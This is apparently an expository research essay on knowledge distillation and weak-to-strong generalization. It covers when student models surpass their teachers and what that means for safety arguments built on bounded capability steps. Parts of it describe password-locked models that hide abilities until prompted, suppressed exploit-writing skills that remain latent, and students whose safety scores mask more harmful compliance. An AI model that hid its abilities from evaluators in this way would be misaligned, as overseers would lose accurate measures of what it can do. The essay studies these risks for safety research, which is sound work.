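A student can also surpass its teacher when nobody filters the teacher's outputs, because many outputs together can contain more information than any one of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, study this in language models trained on text from many sources, which they call experts. A model "transcends" its experts if its average score $R$ beats that of the best one:

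$$R(\text{student}) > \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

In distillation the experts are the teachers, or a single teacher whose answers vary from one sample to the next.

A student cannot outperform the best of its teachers by exact copying alone. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for experts who are all equally likely to answer any given question. A student that copies them exactly answers with the average of their probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best one.

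Abreu and colleagues describe three ways around this limit. In skill denoising, the student removes random errors, which requires the experts' errors to be independent. In skill selection, it follows the best expert on each topic, which requires experts to write mostly about what they know. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer. This requires enough examples of such combinations for the student to learn the method instead of memorising the examples.

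### Random errors vanish and systematic errors harden

Suppose a teacher takes a test with two types of question. On 70% of the questions, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. On the other 30%, it makes a systematic error, giving one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its expected score is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 51\%$.

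A student that learns these probabilities and samples from them also scores 51%. But developers often run models at a lower temperature, a setting $\tau$ that changes each probability $p(a)$ to

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Near zero, the model always gives its likeliest answer.

| Temperature | Right where errors are scattered | Right where there is a misconception | Score |
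|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 3% | 71% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

At the lowest temperature, the student beats its teacher's ordinary score by 19 points, but it fails every question on which the teacher had a misconception. The teacher had a 66% chance of getting such a question right at least once in three attempts. The student gives the same wrong answer every time, so if the next student is trained on its answers, the right answer will never appear in the training data.

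The second premise, that the student stays within the teacher's capability envelope, therefore fails if the developer tested the teacher with single samples at temperature 1. It holds if the developer scored the teacher's most common answer over repeated samples, because with 15 samples per question the teacher also scores about 70%. Running the teacher near temperature zero gives the same forecast of the student's score with one answer per question.

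This forecast is less reliable for long outputs. Two programs or essays are rarely identical, so counting votes for matching answers doesn't work. Huang, Block and colleagues showed that choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer.

Voting also can't reveal the teacher's misconceptions, because the wrong answer wins those votes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this kind of error with three functions: the truth $t_0$, a teacher $t$ and a student $s$. They define the error between any two as half the average squared difference, and show that

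$$E_{t_0 s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0 t} + \mathbb{E}\left[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\right].$$

The left side is the gap between the student's error on the real task and its error in imitating the teacher. If the true value is 10 and the teacher answers 8, a student that answers 9 and one that answers 7 both have an imitation error of 0.5. Their true errors are 0.5 and 4.5, compared with the teacher's 2. A developer who tracks only the distillation loss can't tell which student they are training. When imitation is perfect, the last term is zero and the student has the same error as the teacher.

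Hara and Hino then add to the truth a component that the teacher can't represent. Making this component stronger increases the student's true error but doesn't affect its training or its imitation error, and a larger student barely reduces the gap. They contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher's errors were random and a well-tuned student could do better than its teacher. Their networks are small and idealised, but no student can average out an error that is the same every time.

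### Chess players who make different mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested denoising on chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games, drawing on about a billion games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models weren't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

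At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. The model with the 1,000 cap was about 500 points above the best player in its data. On the similar Elo scale, that lead makes the stronger side a favourite by more than 15 to 1. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures.

The advantage came from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning from a typical position by about two percentage points, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders. A developer who tested the model on single positions might have dismissed the two-point gain, but the model had about 38 chances to avoid a blunder in each game.

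The model with a cap of 1,500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its data was not diverse enough. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 can resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. Players' choices did become less varied as the cap rose, although the researchers could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game. If they are right, denoising helps less as teachers improve, because more of the teachers' remaining errors are systematic. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new kinds of reasoning.

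Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with invented facts. They built a network of about 54,500 facts about fictional people, places and other entities, so the model they trained, GPT-2, could not have encountered them before. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

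Both experiments involve many teachers, and testing each separately would have revealed nothing unusual. For example, no chess player in the first model's data was rated above 1,000. A developer who distils from several models therefore has to test their combined vote, even if each model has already been checked.

### When a student of the same size beats its teacher

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, showed that a network can improve on a teacher of the same design. They trained a network to classify pictures, then trained another from a new random starting point to match the first one's probabilities on the same pictures. The table gives the networks' error rates on new pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 categories.

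| Network design | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% |

Pure distillation worked best here, unlike in Lu and Liu's experiments with language models. But the gains were unreliable. A second student of the first design, trained the same way from another random start, improved only half as much, reaching an error of 17.61%. On the easier CIFAR-10 test, three of the eight students were slightly worse than their teachers. Training further generations brought inconsistent gains that soon levelled off.

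The comparison also overstates the students' achievement. The teachers misclassified 17% or 18% of new pictures but almost none of their training pictures, so the outputs that the students learned from were nearly free of errors. Furlanello and colleagues' two small language models improved only when the true text was also part of the loss. They suggest this may be because the teachers of those models had not fitted their training text nearly as well. For the safety argument, the developer should therefore grade the teacher on the prompts used for distillation as well as on a separate test.

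Clean labels alone don't explain the improvement, since the teachers had trained on them too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that self-distillation implicitly combines two networks. Suppose a car can be recognised by its headlights or its wheels, and every other category also has two such features. Both features are visible in 80% of pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%. A network learns whichever feature its random starting weights favour. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures. The network memorises the rest, which doesn't help it with new pictures, so it gets 10% of those wrong.

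A student with a new random start learns one feature on its own. To match the teacher's exact probabilities, it must also learn the teacher's feature, because faint traces of that feature in other pictures (such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes) shift those probabilities. Half the time the two features are the same, and the student's error stays at 10%. Otherwise it has both features and makes no errors, so the average error is 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a result with the same proportions for a simple two-layer network. A single model has an error of about $0.5\mu$, where $\mu$ depends on the data, and self-distillation reduces this to at most $0.26\mu$. A large enough ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged, has an error of at most $0.01\mu$.

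In their experiments, single networks of one design averaged 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a self-distilled student reached 73.1%, and an ensemble of ten networks reached 76.9%. The self-distilled student never beat the ensemble across six designs and two image datasets, so the ensemble's score would have worked as an upper limit. Measuring that limit requires training several siblings of the teacher, which is hardly feasible when one training run costs many millions of dollars. Testing the teacher repeatedly wouldn't reveal the limit, because on this account the teacher lacks the feature that the student adds. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher probably gains less this way, because it starts with the same features.

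Later generations may add little variety either. *Born-Again Neural Networks* reported good results from averaging successive generations, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 this did worse than averaging networks trained independently from scratch.

### A language model trained on its own unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger gain from a student that did start as a copy of its teacher. They had a language model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, adjusting the temperature and excluding the least likely tokens. They discarded empty and one-line responses, then trained the same model on the rest without testing whether the solutions worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming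 problems. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

Their explanation is that at some points in a program only one token is right, while at others several approaches are reasonable and the model benefits from trying different ones. A low temperature helps where only one token is right but hurts where the model should explore. Training on samples without the unlikely tokens can suppress tokens that would break the program and still leave the model a choice of approaches. As in long chains of reasoning, a small improvement at each point where only one token is right can produce a large gain overall.

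This result is awkward for a developer who wants a bounded step. The researchers also tried the original Qwen model at many temperatures, and its best score was 43.5%, so a developer using the low-temperature test that works for simple questions would have predicted a gain of one point instead of thirteen. Even with five attempts per problem, the original model solved only 53.5%, slightly less than the student solved with one. The teacher might still solve every problem the student can if given 64 attempts, but a bound that loose would allow a very large step.

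### Following the best source on each topic

Skill selection does not need a low temperature. Suppose one teacher answers 90% of law questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and another does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the two subjects. If 90% of the answers in each subject come from the better teacher, a student that copies the data exactly scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$. If both teachers answer equally often in both subjects, the student scores 60%. In the first case, the student needs no outside test to identify the better teacher, because that teacher's answers are more common in the data.

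For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a gain of this kind requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g_a(x) - g_b(x)\big)\right] > 0,$$

where $r$ is an expert's expected score on question $x$ and $g$ is the chance that the expert is the one who answers it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An expert who is better at everything and also writes more satisfies it, but mixing in the weaker expert's answers still lowers the student's score below the better expert's.

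To test selection, they divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some areas than others. With enough experts, the trained model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts wrote more selectively about what they knew.

Selection is fairly easy to bound. If a student copies its teachers exactly, its success rate on each question is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't do better than the best teacher on that question. A developer can test every teacher on every task and use the highest score on each task as the upper limit. The teachers' average scores, both 60% in the example above, would not work as a limit.

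### Combining what no single source combined

That limit no longer holds when a task needs knowledge from two teachers at once. In Abreu and colleagues' third experiment, some experts knew who had written a film and others knew which awards the writer had won. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had to say which award the film's writer had won. It was trained on the separate facts and on up to 80,000 combined facts that lay within a single expert's knowledge, then tested on combinations that no single expert knew.

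The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered 34% of the new combinations correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would get 20%. Rephrasing the separate facts in several ways raised the result to 37%. The model got over 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate answer, the writer's name, which split the unfamiliar question into two familiar ones.

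Abreu and colleagues explain when a student should learn to combine facts by comparing two lookup tables. A student that memorises needs one entry for every combined fact in its training data, $|D|$ in all. A student that combines needs only the separate facts, $|F|$, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for learning the method. If training favours the simpler solution, it should choose combining when

$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa.$$

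The experiment used 80,000 combined facts and about 54,500 separate ones, so it meets this condition unless $\kappa$ is large. The model still failed on about two thirds of the new combinations when it had to answer directly, and its accuracy rose gradually with the number of examples. The condition therefore seems to indicate a tendency, and a developer could not use it to calculate when a new ability will appear.

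Gains from new combinations are the hardest to forecast from tests of the teachers. Every expert in this experiment would have failed every test question, and a vote among them would not have helped. A better test lets the teachers work together, with one identifying the writer and another the award, but somebody has to think of the combination first. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to test.

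A developer can reduce the problem by distilling from a single teacher that already has all the skills, since that teacher can attempt the combinations itself. This helps less if the teacher is an amplified system whose copies each worked with different documents or tools, because the student may combine material that was split between copies. The developer would need to test the student directly for the most dangerous combinations, which is possible only after training it.

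## When the student already knows more than its teacher

Developers usually start a student from a base model, which has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, rather than from random weights. They then train it further on the teacher's outputs. The student therefore has abilities that did not come from the teacher, and training may bring them out unintentionally. This starting point affects how far the teacher's capabilities limit the student's.

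A student with random weights can do nothing useful before training. Filtering, averaging and combining the teacher's outputs can make the student better than any single output, but its training data comes from the teacher, so a capability ceiling that allows for these effects is reasonable.

A student may also start from the same base model as its teacher. Suppose a base model can write code that exploits security flaws, and a developer trains it to stop doing so before using it as a teacher. The teacher then shows no such ability in ordinary tests. A second copy of the base model, trained only on the teacher's history essays, can probably still write exploits because it was never trained not to. The teacher's measured capabilities are therefore a reliable upper limit on the student's only if the developer measured them under strong elicitation, which would probably have recovered the suppressed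 ability.

If the student starts from a stronger base model, its capabilities stay within the teacher's only if it imitates the teacher closely. Where it imitates imperfectly, it can use its own greater ability, which tests of the teacher don't measure.

### Students with random weights and 24 teachers

Lu and Liu tested how teachers of very different strength affect a student that starts from random weights. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. For each pair they tried six values of the mixing weight $\alpha$, from 0.2 to 1, and reported the best. The table gives each teacher's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, with the student's gain in brackets.

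| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 34.9% (−0.5%) | 37.0% (−0.4%) | 38.5% (−0.8%) | 39.4% (+0.9%) |
| 30 billion | 37.8% (+1.3%) | 39.4% (+1.4%) | 41.5% (+2.6%) | 42.7% (+4.3%) |
| 50 billion | 38.1% (+0.7%) | 39.9% (+1.5%) | 42.9% (+3.4%) | 43.7% (+3.2%) |
| 80 billion | 38.5% (+0.9%) | 41.9% (+1.8%) | 43.6% (+3.6%) | 44.9% (+3.9%) |
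| 100 billion | 38.8% (+0.7%) | 41.9% (+1.9%) | 43.7% (+3.3%) | 45.2% (+3.2%) |
| 300 billion | 40.1% (+1.5%) | 43.2% (+4.3%) | 45.4% (+3.5%) | 46.6% (+2.8%) |

The gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher, which averaged 40.1%. A gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 points, which leaves the student near 41.8%, below both teachers that produced that gain. These figures are approximate because Lu and Liu calculated the percentage gain on each benchmark and then averaged the gains. By the same rough calculation, the student finished above 11 of the 24 teachers, but without distillation it would already have beaten ten of these and tied with the eleventh. Distillation did not lift the student from below its teacher to above it in any pair.

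Much of what the students learned again came from the ordinary text in the mix, since the best $\alpha$ in six of the 11 pairs was 0.2, the lowest value tried. Some of the smaller gains may be noise. A gain of 0.7% is only 0.3 points, and choosing the best of six settings by their results somewhat inflates every gain.

Two teachers come closer to what the safety argument requires. Students of the 8-billion-parameter teachers trained on 80 and 100 billion tokens got their best benchmark results from pure distillation ($\alpha = 1$). They scored roughly 41.7% and 41.4%, more than three points below their teachers, which is consistent with a ceiling, at least on average.

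The effects also varied with the kind of text. Lu and Liu measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on unseen text from the training source and on 11 other collections. The largest improvement was 4.3% on the training source and 8.9% on the other collections. One small teacher made the student slightly worse on text from the training source but 1.6% better on the other collections. A developer who tracked only the training source would have missed that improvement.

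### Password-locked models

A pretrained student can have latent capability, an ability that it doesn't show until somebody elicits it. To study this with a known hidden ability, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model.

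The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming or mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked good performance on others, and fine-tuning could restore abilities locked with a different password.

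Without the password, a locked model resembles a strong student distilled from a weak teacher. Its answers stay within the weak teacher's range, so testing them would support the second premise, even though one example can remove the limit. The resemblance is imperfect because the locked model was also trained on good answers behind the password, which kept its hidden ability in use. A student trained only on weak answers might lose more of its original ability.

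Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on solutions by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, though worse than they were with the password. Recovery was limited when many demonstrations were wrong or the model could not imitate them well, no matter how many the researchers added. They therefore consider fine-tuning a good way to elicit current models' abilities, but a potentially unreliable one when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any available demonstrator.

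### A thousand examples of reasoning

Researchers have also found similar jumps in models whose abilities nobody had deliberately hidden. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to have long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

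The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems). On a broader set of competition problems it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and on doctoral-level science questions from 49.0% to 56.6%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, but choosing 1,000 at random or by a single criterion gave much worse results.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. A set this small, with nearly half its solutions judged wrong, is unlikely to have taught the student much new mathematics, so the student probably learned to make better use of what it already knew.

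The student did not surpass its teacher, which solved 18 of the 30 AIME problems. Muennighoff and colleagues raised the student's score to 17 by suppressing the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait" so that it would continue. This helped up to a point, after which the model could get stuck in loops. Other students in their comparison also scored below their teachers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. These teachers were all strong reasoners, so the scores don't show what happens when the student has more latent ability than its teacher.

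Several other results fit the same explanation. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model trained on 817 selected examples scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark. It proposes that a few examples can elicit complex reasoning if pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the examples show how to use it. In *LIMR* (2025), reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems worked as well as on the full set of 8,523. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiment, concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights.

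Whether an ability was latent is partly a matter of interpretation, because it is hard to distinguish an ability that training released from one that a well-prepared model learned very quickly. Either way, a developer can't keep the step small just by limiting how much teacher output the student sees. Sampling the base model repeatedly may not predict the size of the step, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that a majority vote over 64 of its answers still did worse than the trained student. The base model's pass@64 could be higher than its voting score, but they did not report it.

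### Weak-to-strong generalization

The possibility that a weak teacher could bring out a strong student's abilities also offers hope, because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, with labels that contain human mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models as stand-ins for those people. They reasoned that the weak supervisor only has to indicate which of the strong model's existing skills the task requires, rather than teach it a new one.

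The experiment has three parts. A small model trains on correct labels and becomes the teacher. A large base model then trains on the teacher's labels, errors included. Finally, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, to show what it can do with good supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

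"Ceiling" in this formula means the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A positive PGR means the student has outperformed its teacher.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% with teachers close to their own size. The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

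Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. Their confidence loss trains the student's prediction $f(x)$ towards

$$(1-\beta)\,f_T(x) + \beta\,\hat{f}(x),$$

where $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's label, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, and $\beta$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student leans towards "no". The target becomes $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3$, so training favours the student's answer. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the safety argument it is no longer pure distillation, because half of the target comes from the student.

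One explanation for these gains is that the teacher and student have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the example of a student that scores 60% before training, learns from a teacher that scores 70%, and ends at 75%. If their correct answers are statistically independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, which leaves room for the improvement. If the student is right only where the teacher is also right, that figure is only 70%. Comparing their scores before training therefore can't rule out that a lower-scoring student will end above its teacher.

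The student also does better because its teacher's mistakes are hard to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Training for longer could reduce this benefit. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

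In another test, a small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the largest model. This chain worked better than a single large step on chess puzzles. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. The growth in capability came from each larger model's pretraining, not from amplification as in Christiano's scheme.

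### Later methods and their limits

Later work has tried to make better use of weak labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When this probability is high, the student trains on its own answer; otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the datasets covered science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA).

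| Teacher and dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, selective training | Trained on correct labels | PGR, plain and selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 46%, 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% | 4%, 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 21%, 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 45%, 71% |
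| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 18%, 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 21%, 45% |

The selective student beat its teacher in every row, but most of the gap often remained. The method also needs correct labels from another dataset to train the student's estimate of what it knows, so the weak teacher is not its only supervision. With GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, the older confidence loss left the student at 62.2%, below the teacher. PGR depends on the models and the task, so comparing figures from different setups is weak evidence of which method is better.

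*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares the weak teacher before and after its alignment training, and uses the change to choose better training text. It scores each possible next token with

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{after}},$$

where $\alpha$ here sets how much the change counts. Suppose alignment training raised one token's probability from 0.4 to 0.5 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The aligned teacher would usually choose the first token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second scores higher because its probability tripled. The method excludes tokens that the aligned teacher considers very unlikely, and then trains the strong model on the resulting text. Average gains on two instruction-following benchmarks were about 16.5% over the strong models' starting point.

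To keep the step bounded, a developer has to check the teacher with the contrastive scoring switched on, because the scoring can make uncommon behaviour common.

Refining weak labels may also have limits. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied methods in which the strong model sees some of the teacher's labels as examples and then writes its own. They assume that a model first infers a hidden concept, roughly the kind of task it faces, and then answers. If the weak examples lead it to the wrong concept 20% of the time, a fifth of the new labels will follow the wrong concept, and collecting more such labels won't fix this. Training directly on the weak labels also has an irreducible error. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a better procedure exists under their assumptions, but they consider it impractical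 for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### When disagreement with the teacher is the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relationship between a student's improvement and its failure to imitate. For two functions $f$ and $g$, let $d(f,g)$ be their average squared difference over the data. If $f^\star$ is the truth, $T$ the teacher and $S$ the student, then

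$$d(S,f^\star) \le d(T,f^\star) - d(S,T).$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers. For it to hold, the student must be able to represent the truth exactly, and it must find the function closest to the teacher's among all those it can represent. These functions must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when pretraining has fixed the student's internal features and fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer.

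The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student, the teacher and the truth can be pictured as three points, with the student at the point in its set closest to the teacher. The set is convex and also contains the truth, so the student could move a little towards the truth without leaving the set. That move can't bring it closer to the teacher, so the angle at the student, between the teacher and the truth, must be at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

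With a final linear layer and no limits on its weights, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error in the example is exactly 0.18. The student's features can reproduce 0.18 of the teacher's 0.30 error, so the student learns that part. They can't reproduce the remaining 0.12, so the student leaves it out, which accounts for all of its improvement over the teacher.

Hara and Hino's analysis showed that disagreeing with the teacher can also make a student worse. Charikar and colleagues' assumptions exclude that case, but real students may not satisfy them. In simulations, the student's gain over its teacher closely matched the disagreement between them. When the researchers instead trained a weak student with a strong teacher, the disagreement matched how far the student fell short of the teacher. A larger student could also be the weaker model if it had too little pretraining data,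 so size alone doesn't determine which model is stronger.

They also tried to predict how well various molecules dissolve in fat, using eight weak teachers. Subtracting the disagreement from each teacher's error correctly identified the best student, but all eight students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 larger than the subtraction gave. On real data, then, the simple formula was useful for ranking students but too optimistic as a guarantee. A second version of the theorem allows for these larger errors by adding terms for limited data and for a student that can't represent the truth exactly.

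Later papers relax the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the need for a convex set and for a student that can represent the truth, but their inequality has a leftover term that can cancel the gain. The term disappears if the student matches an average of the teachers that could have produced that student, which loosely resembles averaging out one teacher's accidental errors. In one simplified model, they prove that the term vanishes as the student grows while some disagreement between student and teacher remains, so a large enough student reliably beats its teacher.

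### Two arguments that need opposite students

Weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to exceed its teacher's capabilities, while the bounded-step argument requires that it doesn't. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference between the student's error and the teacher's is at most of the order of the square root of their disagreement. If a student fits its teacher perfectly with unlimited data, it performs the same as the teacher. Yao and colleagues regard this as a limitation and recommend stopping training early, but a developer who wants a bounded step would want the student to match the teacher.

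The conflict is easy to see in numbers. Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a minimum improvement, while a safety argument needs a maximum. For average squared error, the triangle inequality provides one:

$$\sqrt{d(S,f^\star)} \ge \sqrt{d(T,f^\star)} - \sqrt{d(S,T)}.$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error can't be below about 0.04. If the developer trains until the disagreement is at most 0.003, the student's error can't be below about 0.24. The second student is much easier to bound, but it loses most of the improvement that supporters of weak-to-strong generalization want. In the linear case, where the gain equals the disagreement, it improves on its teacher by at most 0.003.

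This bound is an average over the prompts in the data, like the distance bounds for language models. It doesn't cover other kinds of prompts, or capabilities that a few more examples might bring out. A strong model that closely imitates a weak teacher on everyday tasks may therefore meet the bound and still retain a large latent capability.

A developer could try to get both benefits by checking the student's base model before distillation. The upper limit would cover what either the teacher or the base model can do under strong elicitation, plus an allowance for combining their skills. This would work if the base model is already well tested. If the base model is new, the large capability step has already happened in pretraining, and distillation from a weak teacher doesn't undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest testing the base model by fine-tuning it on good demonstrations,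 but this test is least dependable for abilities that no available demonstrator has.

Another option is to let only the judge model exceed its teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision might produce highly capable reward models or safety classifiers, which developers could use to align other models. A developer could use such a judge to filter a checked teacher's outputs, then train a copy of the teacher on those that pass. Apart from copying errors, the acceptance rate would limit how much more likely any behaviour could become, however the judge chooses. The copy would gain some of the judge's better judgement, and the judge would have fewer opportunities to do damage because it only gives scores. The judge would still need its own check, as any filter does.

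The most ambitious plan would limit the student's dangerous abilities to the teacher's level and rely on its good values to generalise beyond that level. The student might then understand what its users want better than its teacher does, without becoming better at breaking into computers. But the losses used for distillation don't separate these abilities, and the pretrained knowledge that helps a student understand what a user means may also help it find a security flaw.

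The limited evidence doesn't favour this combination. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the task closest to learning values was predicting people's preferences. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task, while the largest students often recovered more than 50% on language tasks. The comparison is rough, because the language tasks included some questions about ethics and a model can predict preferences without acting on them. But if the pattern holds, a student with room to exceed its teacher will improve more in ability than in its understanding of what people want.

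## Whether the student inherits the teacher's checked conduct

The third premise, that the student keeps its teacher's conduct, needs its own evidence, because a limit on what a student can do doesn't determine how it behaves. A student can lose the teacher's good conduct or inherit bad conduct that the check missed. It can also behave badly in ways the teacher didn't, because of the model it started from or the way the developer trained it.

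### Good conduct that does not carry over

Wang warns that a student can match its teacher's main score and still lose other things, and lists nine kinds of loss that such a score can hide. The warning applies to conduct too. For example, a student may keep its teacher's correct answers but become worse at declining questions it can't answer, or keep the teacher's style of refusal but become easier to trick.

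Even a safety score can hide such a loss. Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful and half only sound harmful, and the teacher handles 90% of each half correctly. A student that handles 80% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones correctly also scores 90%, but it helps with twice as many harmful requests. Wang's evidence comes from separate studies of different losses, so it shows that these losses occur but not how often. The paper proposes that developers publish what each distilled model has lost and why the loss is acceptable.

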